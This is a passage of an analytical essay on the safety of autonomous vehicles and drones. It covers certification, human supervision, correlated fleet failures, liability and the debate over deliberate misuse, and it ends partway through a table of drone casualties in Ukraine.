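In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks some of the vehicles afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the two-seat Cybercab. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator pedal or mirrors.

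NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on its decision that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab. The wording of a standard can be open to dispute. A rule about how a brake pedal must work could mean that every car needs a pedal, or only apply to cars that have one. Nuro avoided this problem in 2020 by obtaining an exemption for its delivery vehicle. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has started work on eight changes to its standards over the past year, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

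The inquiry concerns compliance with the law, and NHTSA has not concluded that the missing controls make the Cybercab dangerous. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) points out that passengers can't take over in an emergency. Passengers in the back of a driverless Jaguar can't do much either, because they would have to climb into the front seat and work out what was wrong, probably within a second or two. A steering wheel is more useful once the car has stopped, when a police officer or firefighter can get in and drive it out of the way.

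### Whether a human would have helped

The autonomy claim is based on the assumption that a human in control can step in. To step in, a person has to see the danger, understand it in time and have working controls. People nominally responsible for a vehicle differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

| Person | Sees the danger | Can steer or brake | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | Usually | Yes | About a second |
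| Inattentive supervisor | After looking up | Yes | Up to about 10 seconds |
| Robotaxi passenger | Perhaps | At most by asking the car to pull over | Varies |
| Remote assistant | By camera, once connected | No | Often too long for an emergency |
| Remote driver | By camera | Yes | Reaction time plus transmission delay |

ISO 26262 is of limited help here because it covers only malfunctions. A car can misjudge what is in front of it even when every part works as designed, and a separate standard covers that problem. In the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, poor design mattered more than broken equipment.

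The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at roughly 44 mph. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but its response was held back for another second by a delay Uber had added to prevent sudden braking for false alarms.

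Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle such emergencies. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. The stopping distance supports this, since a driver at 44 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs less than 60 metres to stop.

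The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

So the crash supports the claim that a capable human can prevent harm, but it also shows that a human in the driver's seat may not be capable when it matters. The operator's presence may even have made the car more dangerous. Uber's Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. In simulations of 20 ways Herzberg might have moved, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber might have been more reluctant to switch this system off, or to delay its own software's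 braking, if it hadn't been counting on the operator.

### Why supervision fails

People predictably get bored when a task gives them little to do. Brewer and colleagues cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 principle that people perform best when a task is neither too demanding nor too easy. Automation can relieve a driver who has too much to do, but it can also leave the driver with too little.

In driving simulator experiments, people took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving than when they had been driving themselves. In the earlier example, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who reacts in one second just manages to stop for a pedestrian 28 metres ahead. With an extra 0.8 seconds, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h, and with an extra 1.5 seconds, at the full 50 km/h.

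Better software can make a car less safe if it leads the driver to pay less attention. Suppose a system needs its driver to take over once every 100 miles, and an alert driver succeeds 99% of the time. The car and driver together then fail once every 10,000 miles. If engineers improve the software so that the driver has to take over only once every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and succeeds only 80% of the time, they fail once every 5,000 miles, which is twice as often.

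Railways began fitting streetcars with "dead man's pedals" in the 1890s to stop runaways if the driver fell asleep or became ill. Modern locomotives have alerters, which apply the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. Alerters have greatly reduced crashes, but Brewer and colleagues report that some drivers learn to reset them while lightly asleep. A car that only checks for a hand on the steering wheel could have the same weakness. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are probably better, although a driver can look at the road without paying attention.

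Airline pilots and control-room staff face similar problems, but they have colleagues, regular training and supervisors, which a driver alone in a private car lacks. A warning helps only if it comes early enough, and Brewer and colleagues doubted that the lane-centering systems of the time could give the roughly 20 seconds' warning common in aviation. Software may also fail to detect that the driver needs to take over. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concern that their driver assistance may not detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*).

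### When the human makes it worse

A person who can take over may do so badly. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. Three days later, Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the driver had told the sheriff's office he was using Tesla's automated driving technology. It wasn't yet clear whether the technology had played a part in the crash.

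According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data recovered from the car showed that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where the car needed to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed at more than 70 mph, with over five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit.

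The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. It also treats the NTSB's report as a finding that he caused the crash, but that report was preliminary, and investigators had not yet determined the probable cause. The data show that someone or something pressed the pedal to the floor, but not why. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July and that he had not entered a plea by mid-July.

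Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the car was not autonomous. The crash is poor evidence against driverless cars, because it depended on a pedal that let the driver overrule the software, and a car without pedals can't crash in this way. Removing the controls prevents mistaken interventions as well as rescues, but ISO 26262's controllability rating reflects only the rescues.

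The wider record doesn't show which effect is larger. Shepardson reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. The investigations include crashes like the one in Katy, where the driver had overridden the system, but they leave out every time a driver stepped in and there was no crash.

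### A safe stop in the wrong situation

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is better evidence for the autonomy claim, because nobody was in the driver's seat. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. It stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

After a minor collision, a driverless car should usually pull over to clear the lane. In this crash, though, Cruise told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the impact for one from the side, and so moved the car when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This finding deserves some weight because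 it was unfavourable to the company that paid for the work.

Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Developers are unlikely to encounter such a rare situation in testing, whereas most people would know what to do without any training. But a human driver caused the initial collision and drove away, leaving an injured woman in the road, so the crash doesn't show that human drivers are safer overall.

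### What remote staff can do

Remote assistants can replace some of a driver's judgment if the car can wait, as it could in the earlier example of the empty bag. They are much less useful when the car is about to hit somebody.

The San Francisco crash shows how little time a remote worker may have to intervene. At 7 mph a car covers about 10 feet per second, so the robotaxi could have dragged the pedestrian 20 feet in as little as two seconds. In that time, a worker would have had to connect to the car, look at the right camera, understand what had happened and send a command. Remote help would have been more useful if a rule had kept the car still after any collision with a person until someone had checked the cameras. Even then, the software would have had to recognise that the car had hit a person.

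Remote drivers can steer and brake, but the connection adds a delay. With a delay of a quarter of a second, the driver who would just have stopped for the pedestrian 28 metres ahead instead hits them at about 24 km/h. If the connection fails, the car has to stop safely by itself, so it still needs backup systems on board. Remote driving is easier to justify at low speed. At 10 km/h, a car travels only 0.7 metres in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver could reasonably move a stranded robotaxi out of a junction.

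## One fault in many vehicles at once

Remote staff can usually deal with a stranded robotaxi if it is the only one. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got stuck for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and the staff couldn't keep up. A fleet's average failure rate doesn't show how likely it is that many cars will get stuck at once.

### How correlation spreads out the number of failures

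Suppose a fleet has *N* vehicles, and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is *N* × *p*, however the vehicles are connected. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each vehicle contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each vehicle's link with each of the other *N* − 1 adds *r* times as much again, so for the whole fleet

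variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a day's count typically lies from the average. With *p* = 0.001, it is as follows:

| Correlation | 3,000 vehicles (average 3 failures a day) | 20,000 vehicles (average 20 failures a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 63 |
| 1 | 95 | 632 |

With a correlation of 1, the smaller fleet has no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 3,000 vehicles fail on the remaining day. Even a correlation of 0.01 could mean that 300 of the 3,000 vehicles fail together about once every three years, while an average of 2.7 fail separately on each of the other days.

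A larger fleet doesn't average out this risk. If failures are independent, growing the fleet from 3,000 to 20,000 vehicles reduces the standard deviation of the number of failures from 58% of the average to 22%. With a correlation of 0.01 between vehicles, the standard deviation stays at a little over three times the average. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000.

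Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If each failure did the same harm however many others happened that day, both kinds of fleet would do equal harm in the long run. But suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests for help a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

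Shared faults also make a good safety record less informative. If a fault shared across a fleet appears on average once in 1,000 days, there is a 48% chance that it won't appear in two years. Waymo's low average crash rate is strong evidence about ordinary crashes, but its margins of error are calculated as if crashes happen independently.

### Common-cause failure

When one fault or event makes several units fail together, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. They worry about it mainly because a backup can fail along with the part it backs up. A simple way to estimate it is the beta factor, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Beta is the share of a part's failures whose cause affects all the identical parts at once.

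In the earlier example of three controllers that vote, each had a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip, and independent failures would disable two or more on about one trip in 33 million. If just 1% of each controller's failures have a shared cause, all three fail together on about one trip in a million. If 10% do, all three fail together on about one trip in 100,000, which removes most of the benefit of having three controllers.

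The usual remedy is diversity, such as sensors that work on different principles. A robotaxi company can build diversity into a single car, but it has good reasons to run the same software across its fleet. Identical software is cheaper to test, and what the company learns from one car can improve them all.

### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software included a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses. This feature became a problem only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that 3,067 vehicles had the fault.

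All these vehicles had the fault, but it appeared only when a car met a stopped school bus in certain circumstances, so the failures were spread over weeks. The earliest case Waymo found was on 22 September. The company knows of 12 related police citations up to 14 November and no collisions. It points out that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. However, Claims Journal reports that one car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

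Waymo finished correcting the software in all the vehicles on 17 November 2025, but the school-bus incidents continued. Topka (2025), a NHTSA official, refers in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* to 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented by late November. By late January the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

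At least one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked remote staff whether the bus had its signals on. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Correcting the August fault would probably not have prevented this, because a person made the error. The incident also shows that driverless cars should be compared with real drivers, who often pass school buses too.

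Closed freeway lanes have caused similar trouble. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). If each car independently had a one in 1,000 chance of making this mistake, the chance of three given cars all making it would be one in a billion. A shared weakness in the software is a far better explanation, although human drivers also follow one another into the wrong lane.

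California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over a fault involving closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in closed lanes but was still working on a fix. The other recall that day followed one collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

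### San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and cars stood waiting for answers.

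In its filing with the CPUC, the California commission that licenses robotaxi services, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the worst of the outage. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars must have stopped more than once. Some accounts confused stops with cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to go and fetch it.

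The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymos blocking the streets delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, and that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

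The stoppage caused no known deaths, and most of the people it affected only lost time. But a 40-minute delay could kill a patient whose heart has stopped, and that death would not appear in crash statistics. The same number of stalled cars would be much more dangerous after an earthquake, when many people need help at once. Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

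### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made the cars stop in place. It says some drivers behind them couldn't brake in time and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

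Police said that the likely cause was a system failure and that nobody was hurt. Minor rear-end crashes could have happened without injuries, so both accounts may be right. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that service resumed in parts of Wuhan in August and that Baidu had still not published a cause by September.

Stopping is often the safest response when one automated car has a fault, but when 100 cars stop on the same roads, they endanger the people inside them and everyone behind them. A draft Chinese safety standard would require automated cars to use their own equipment to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help. This would make each car more autonomous and the fleet less likely to fail all at once.

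### Drones that crashed in pairs

A shared fault caused two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones to lose control and crash on the same day in December 2024. Both were flying in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB records that Bloomberg reported in 2025, faulty readings from a laser sensor indicated that the drones had landed, and the software cut power to their propellers about 200 feet (60 metres) up. A recent software update had made such readings more likely in rain. An earlier model also had switches on its underside that detected the ground by touch. Amazon denied that leaving these switches out of the MK30 had caused the crashes.

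The drones fell at a test site, and nobody was hurt. But an MK30 weighs about 35 kg, so at that height it has roughly 20,000 joules of potential energy. That is hundreds of times the American injury limits for small drones flying over people. The shared software and the rain explain why two drones fell, but the harm such a fault could do depends on the drone's physical form and on who is below.

In October 2025 two more MK30s, flying one behind the other, hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. If each flight had a one in 10,000 chance of crashing, and the crashes were independent, the chance of both crashing would be one in 100 million. But the drones shared the same software, route and obstacle, so the second was far more likely to crash once the first had. Grounding the other drones after the first crash could have prevented the second, but only if the company had learned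 of the first quickly enough.

### Shared causes among human drivers

Human drivers can also fail together, because snow, fog and holiday drinking raise the risk for many of them at once. Suppose a group of 3,000 vehicles averages nine failures on the one day in ten with bad weather or a holiday, and 2.33 on each of the other nine. The overall average is still three a day, but the standard deviation rises from 1.7 to about 2.6. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.0004 between vehicles.

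The correlation is so low because even a terrible night for driving leaves most drivers unharmed. Drivers react to the same ice in different ways, and some stay at home. Hospitals and police can also prepare for New Year's Eve, whereas nobody knows when the next software fault will happen. But there are so many human drivers that these small correlations can add up to many deaths. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day, and a holiday that raised everyone's risk by half would add about 50 deaths.

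Cars with human drivers can share mechanical defects too. The Japanese company Takata supplied many carmakers with airbags containing a chemical that could deteriorate over years of heat and humidity. In a crash, the airbag's metal inflator could then burst and throw fragments at the driver. American recalls covered about 67 million Takata inflators, and US authorities have confirmed at least 28 US deaths. That is far more harm than any known fault in a robotaxi fleet has done.

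A Takata airbag inflator had to deteriorate and then go off in a crash, so the deaths were spread over many years. A driver could do nothing about a burst inflator, but the defect didn't cause the crash. A fault in driving software can cause a crash, and can do so in every car that meets the same situation.

### How quickly one correction can spread

The strongest argument for shared software is that a company can correct it everywhere at once. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in 13 days, whereas mechanics had to replace Takata's airbag inflators, and many cars were still waiting years after the recall. A company can also instruct a whole fleet more reliably than anyone could instruct thousands of human drivers. In San Francisco, a Waymo manager said that the company could now send instructions to all its cars during a power cut, so that they would not have to request help at unlit traffic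 lights (Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The same channel can spread a fault just as widely, as the August release did. Companies can limit this by trying new software on a few cars first, but a small trial will often miss a rare fault. The affected cars accumulated about 172,000 vehicle-days in the 56 days from the first known school-bus incident to the end of the update. With 12 citations, that is roughly one per 14,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, a month-long trial with 30 cars would have had only about a 6% chance of producing a citation. Close monitoring would improve the odds of finding the fault, because it can catch incidents that don't lead to citations, such as Waymo's first known case, but the 30 cars would still have had to meet enough school buses.

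A quick fix also helps only if engineers have found the right cause. The later school-bus incidents and the second freeway recall suggest that they can correct one fault and leave others that produce the same behaviour.

### Autonomy or shared systems

These cases have different shared causes, and autonomy was not essential to all of them.

| Case | What the vehicles shared | Could vehicles under human control fail together in this way? |
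|---|---|---|
| School buses | Driving software | Many drivers could pass buses, but not because of one software release |
| San Francisco | Remote staff | No, because drivers don't need permission to cross |
| Wuhan | Apparently a cloud connection | Yes, if the cars needed the connection to move |
| Amazon's drones in Oregon | Software, sensor and rain | Yes, if the pilot could not override the software |
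| Takata airbags | One supplier's part | Yes, and they did |

Ordinary cars can fail together if they share a defective part, and autonomous cars would have little reason to fail together if they had different software and no shared service. The San Francisco stoppage came mainly from the shared service. The cars could drive through intersections where the traffic lights were out, but the company had too little help available for the number of requests it received.

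Autonomy still makes shared faults more dangerous, because it removes the attentive driver who acts as a separate backup in each car. Suppose one software fault strikes all 3,000 cars on the same day, once in 1,000 days. Without drivers, all 3,000 cars cause harm. If every car has a driver who independently corrects the fault nine times out of ten, about 300 cars cause harm, and the correlation between harmful failures falls from 1 to about 0.1. The claim that autonomy creates a new kind of risk is therefore partly right about fleets, but the danger comes from replacing separate drivers with one system. Different backup software or a simple independent braking system could restore some of the protection without a human driver.

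### One company behind every driver

When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, police can fine that driver, and other drivers are not responsible. Waymo owns its cars, writes their software and runs the remote assistance, so it is largely responsible for thousands of cars, which makes it easier to decide whom to hold responsible. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes a company answer for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person inside from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself.

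The company's knowledge may also matter more. A company that has seen its software make a mistake in one car has reason to expect the same mistake in its other cars, whereas human drivers have no reason to know about others who make the same mistake. A court could find it harder to treat a later incident as bad luck, especially after a correction that seems not to have worked.

Even so, a company may not accept responsibility for everything that happens. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" during the power cut, a narrower admission than accepting responsibility for the blocked streets. Waymo had not caused the fire at the substation. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which anyone claiming compensation for a delay would need to know.

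Regulators can set conditions for robotaxi companies that would make no sense for individual drivers. Since July 2026, California has required these companies to have a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in San Francisco had waited more than 50 minutes. The CPUC (2026) also asked Waymo how it would protect riders during disruptions before ruling on the company's request to expand.

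A regulator can also take a whole fleet off the road with one order, which no one could do to human drivers. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China put robotaxi permits on hold for several months after the Wuhan stoppage. Taking a fleet off the road stops a shared fault quickly, but it will cause some crashes if the fleet normally crashes less often than the human drivers its passengers go back to. A narrower order, such as California's freeway ban, avoids some of those crashes when the fault appears only on certain roads.

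Compensation is harder to guarantee when claims arrive together. An insurer that covers separate drivers can rely on most of them not crashing on a given day. If each failure in the fleet of 3,000 leads to a $50,000 claim, the average cost is $150,000 a day, but a day with 300 failures costs $15 million. A company that can pay the average could still be unable to pay everyone its cars hurt on the worst day, so the law may need to require insurance or reserves large enough to cover a fleet-wide failure.

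## Deliberate harm without a driver or pilot on the spot

Better engineering makes accidents from software faults rarer, but more reliable software can make a deliberate attack more harmful because the vehicle does what the attacker wants. A human in control offers no protection if that human is the attacker. The argument that autonomy adds risk is therefore different for attacks, where software could let people do harm they would otherwise be unable or unwilling to attempt.

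### The driver as a guidance system

In 2014 the FBI warned that autonomy could make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon than it is today", according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'*. A year later Jeffrey Lewis of Ohio State University, who studies the history of suicide bombing, developed the argument in *A Smart Bomb in Every Garage*, an essay for START, an American network of terrorism researchers.

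Lewis treats suicide bombing as a technology in which the driver, like the electronics in a guided missile, steers towards the target and reacts to whatever happens on the way. Lewis dates the first known suicide bombing in the Middle East to December 1981, when a driver attacked Iraq's embassy in Beirut and killed 61 people. Groups have to find people, persuade them to die and keep them willing until the attack, which Lewis counts among the hardest parts of sustaining a campaign. A driverless car might provide the guidance without the person, so groups that can't recruit suicide attackers could make similar attacks.

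Some groups have shown interest in such attacks. In a 2018 commentary, Lisinska cited a Finnish security firm's report of "concrete evidence" that ISIS was considering self-driving cars in place of suicide bombers, though that doesn't mean it was close to having them.

Lewis illustrates the value of the guidance with figures for 2001 to 2013, when suicide bombings killed on average 4.5 times as many people as other terrorist attacks. The guidance may not account for the whole difference, since groups may save suicide attackers for the attacks they expect to be deadliest. The need to recruit suicide attackers hasn't been an absolute barrier. Lewis notes in a later essay that the number of suicide attacks worldwide reached a historical high in 2015.

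### What autonomy adds to remote control

An attacker who can stay out of the vehicle gains several advantages, and remote control already provides most of them.

| | Attacker must be there | Attacker risks death | People needed to control 1,000 vehicles at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | Yes | Often | 1,000 |
| Remotely controlled car or drone | No | Much less | About 1,000 |
| Autonomous car or drone | No | Much less | Possibly a few |

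Autonomy differs from remote control only in the last column, which is the basis of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, points out that a million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that an army of that size needs something like a whole state behind it. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. In simplified form,

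deaths = people × vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

Autonomy raises the second factor, while physical form largely determines the third. Form also affects how many vehicles anyone can afford. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that robotic tanks worried him less than "cheap, scalable" weapons, because a new tank cost around $9 million. His argument therefore applies to autonomy in small, cheap machines and would be much weaker for cars. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports his suggestion that one person could deploy enough tiny armed robots to kill many thousands of people, though this is a projection.

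In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell said that people who make only a few dozen armed drones "may as well" pilot them, and that human pilots were more effective at the time. He said only someone who wanted to use tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous. By his account, autonomy adds little to an attack with a few drones. The same largely applies to Lewis's single car, because remote control would also spare the driver.

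The roboticist Ron Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths in war. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use them on the same occasions, and in the same numbers, as they now use soldiers. A weapon that made fewer mistakes per attack could still kill more civilians if it made attacks cheap enough to be common. Similarly, robotaxis that drive more safely can still produce more crashes if they lead to enough extra miles of driving.

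### Critics who point to older weapons

The philosopher Patrick Lin responded to the FBI's warning in *Don't fear the robot car bomb* (2014). He grants that car bombs might tempt more people if the driver no longer had to die, but argues that a driverless car would offer little to fighters who want to die as martyrs. A reader objected that most militants are not suicide bombers, and that armed groups would gladly avoid the cost of training people who can attack only once. Lin and the reader are describing different people, and any attacks that autonomy added would perhaps come mostly from those who don't want to die.

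However, attackers who fear death could already use vehicle bombs without a driverless car. The Oklahoma City bomber walked away from his truck before it exploded in 1995. Lin reports that the bomb killed 168 people, and that vehicle bombs killed or injured about 4,000 people worldwide in the first half of 2014.

The best-known exchange on drones began with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make in 2017. In the film, terrorists get hold of tiny autonomous drones and carry out mass killings. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called it "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed. As quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he rejected four other assumptions:

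- that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- that no effective defence against them would exist
- that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists
- that terrorists could organise large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre accepted that nobody can keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons from terrorists, just as nobody can keep cars from people who drive them into crowds. The comparison is about access to the technology, so it doesn't rule out drones being deadlier than cars.

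Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, while Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective one against large numbers of drones. Both could be right, because a countermeasure can arrive years after the weapon. But their main dispute is about governments. Scharre wrote in a second article, CNAS (2018), that he and his opponents agreed on what was technically feasible and disagreed about how human institutions would respond. He expected governments to keep dangerous weapons under control. Russell wanted a treaty to stop governments from producing the weapons in bulk, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for poison gas. He conceded that small groups would find autonomous weapons increasingly easy to make, but argued that keeping large quantities off the market would still prevent most of the harm.

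A similar debate took place online in 2026, after an article warned that cheap autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. Critics replied that an attacker who wants to kill at random can already drive a truck into a crowd, which takes far less skill and money. Defenders of the warning answered that drones could threaten many more people, and that small states and armed groups could acquire them once large armies had made them cheap. The critics make a good point about what a lone attacker is likely to do now, but it has little bearing on the most harm that a well-equipped group could do later.

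Others have used ordinary road deaths in the same way. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Autonomous Vehicles as Bombs* (2015), which linked to Lewis's essay, a reader writing as Brad Templeton compared deaths from terrorism with 1.2 million road deaths a year and argued that any security measure that delays driverless cars will lead to more deaths. The trade-off is real if the cars are safer and the measure does delay them. But past terrorism deaths happened before driverless cars were for sale, so their number can't show how many deaths the measure would prevent.

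### Attacks by human drivers

One person who is willing to drive an ordinary heavy vehicle into people can kill many of them. A lorry driver killed 86 in Nice in July 2016. Other drivers killed 8 people in New York in October 2017, 35 in the Chinese city of Zhuhai in November 2024 and 14 in New Orleans in January 2025.

A single attack can account for most of a year's deaths, so these cases don't show a trend. Totals also depend on which attacks are counted. Police said the driver in Zhuhai was angry about his divorce settlement, so a count limited to terrorism would leave out those 35 deaths.

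Past attacks support part of the claim about ordinary vehicles. About 3,200 people die in road crashes worldwide on an average day, far more than died in the worst of these attacks. But attackers copy methods that work, which drivers who kill by accident have no reason to do.

Autonomy could prevent some attacks. Dorf on Law's *The Case for Driverless Cars Just Became A Bit Easier to Make* (2017) argues that attacks by human drivers strengthen the case for driverless cars. A passenger can't aim a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, and its makers can program it to avoid people. This protection fails if the attacker controls the software. The owner of a private driverless car might have more opportunity to interfere with the software than a robotaxi passenger, because the robotaxi company keeps control of it.

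The effect on deaths depends on how many attacks autonomy adds and how many it prevents. If each attack kills the same number of people on average, then

change in deaths = (attacks added − attacks prevented) × deaths per attack

Suppose a country has ten vehicle attacks a year, and each kills five people. If driverless cars lead to two more attacks and prevent none, deaths rise from 50 to 60. If they also prevent three of the original ten, deaths fall to 45. An attacker who switches from an ordinary car to a driverless one adds nothing to the total. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a list of possible misuses is not enough to establish that autonomy would increase deaths.

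One of Schneier's readers suggested using the same protections against driverless car bombs as against driven ones. Some would work equally well, such as barriers, which stop a car by resisting its weight and speed, whether or not anyone is driving. Deterrence is harder when the attacker is somewhere else, because they are harder to arrest and less likely to die. For this reason, Lewis wanted carmakers to plan for deliberate misuse as well as accidents, with safeguards that would help investigators trace an attack. He also thought that overreacting to an attack could do more damage than the attack itself.

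### Piloted drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the largest record of armed drones killing civilians. The first two rows below come from *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) and the third from *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), both by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine.

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Killed by all weapons | Short-range drones' share of deaths |
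|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 2,088 | 11% |
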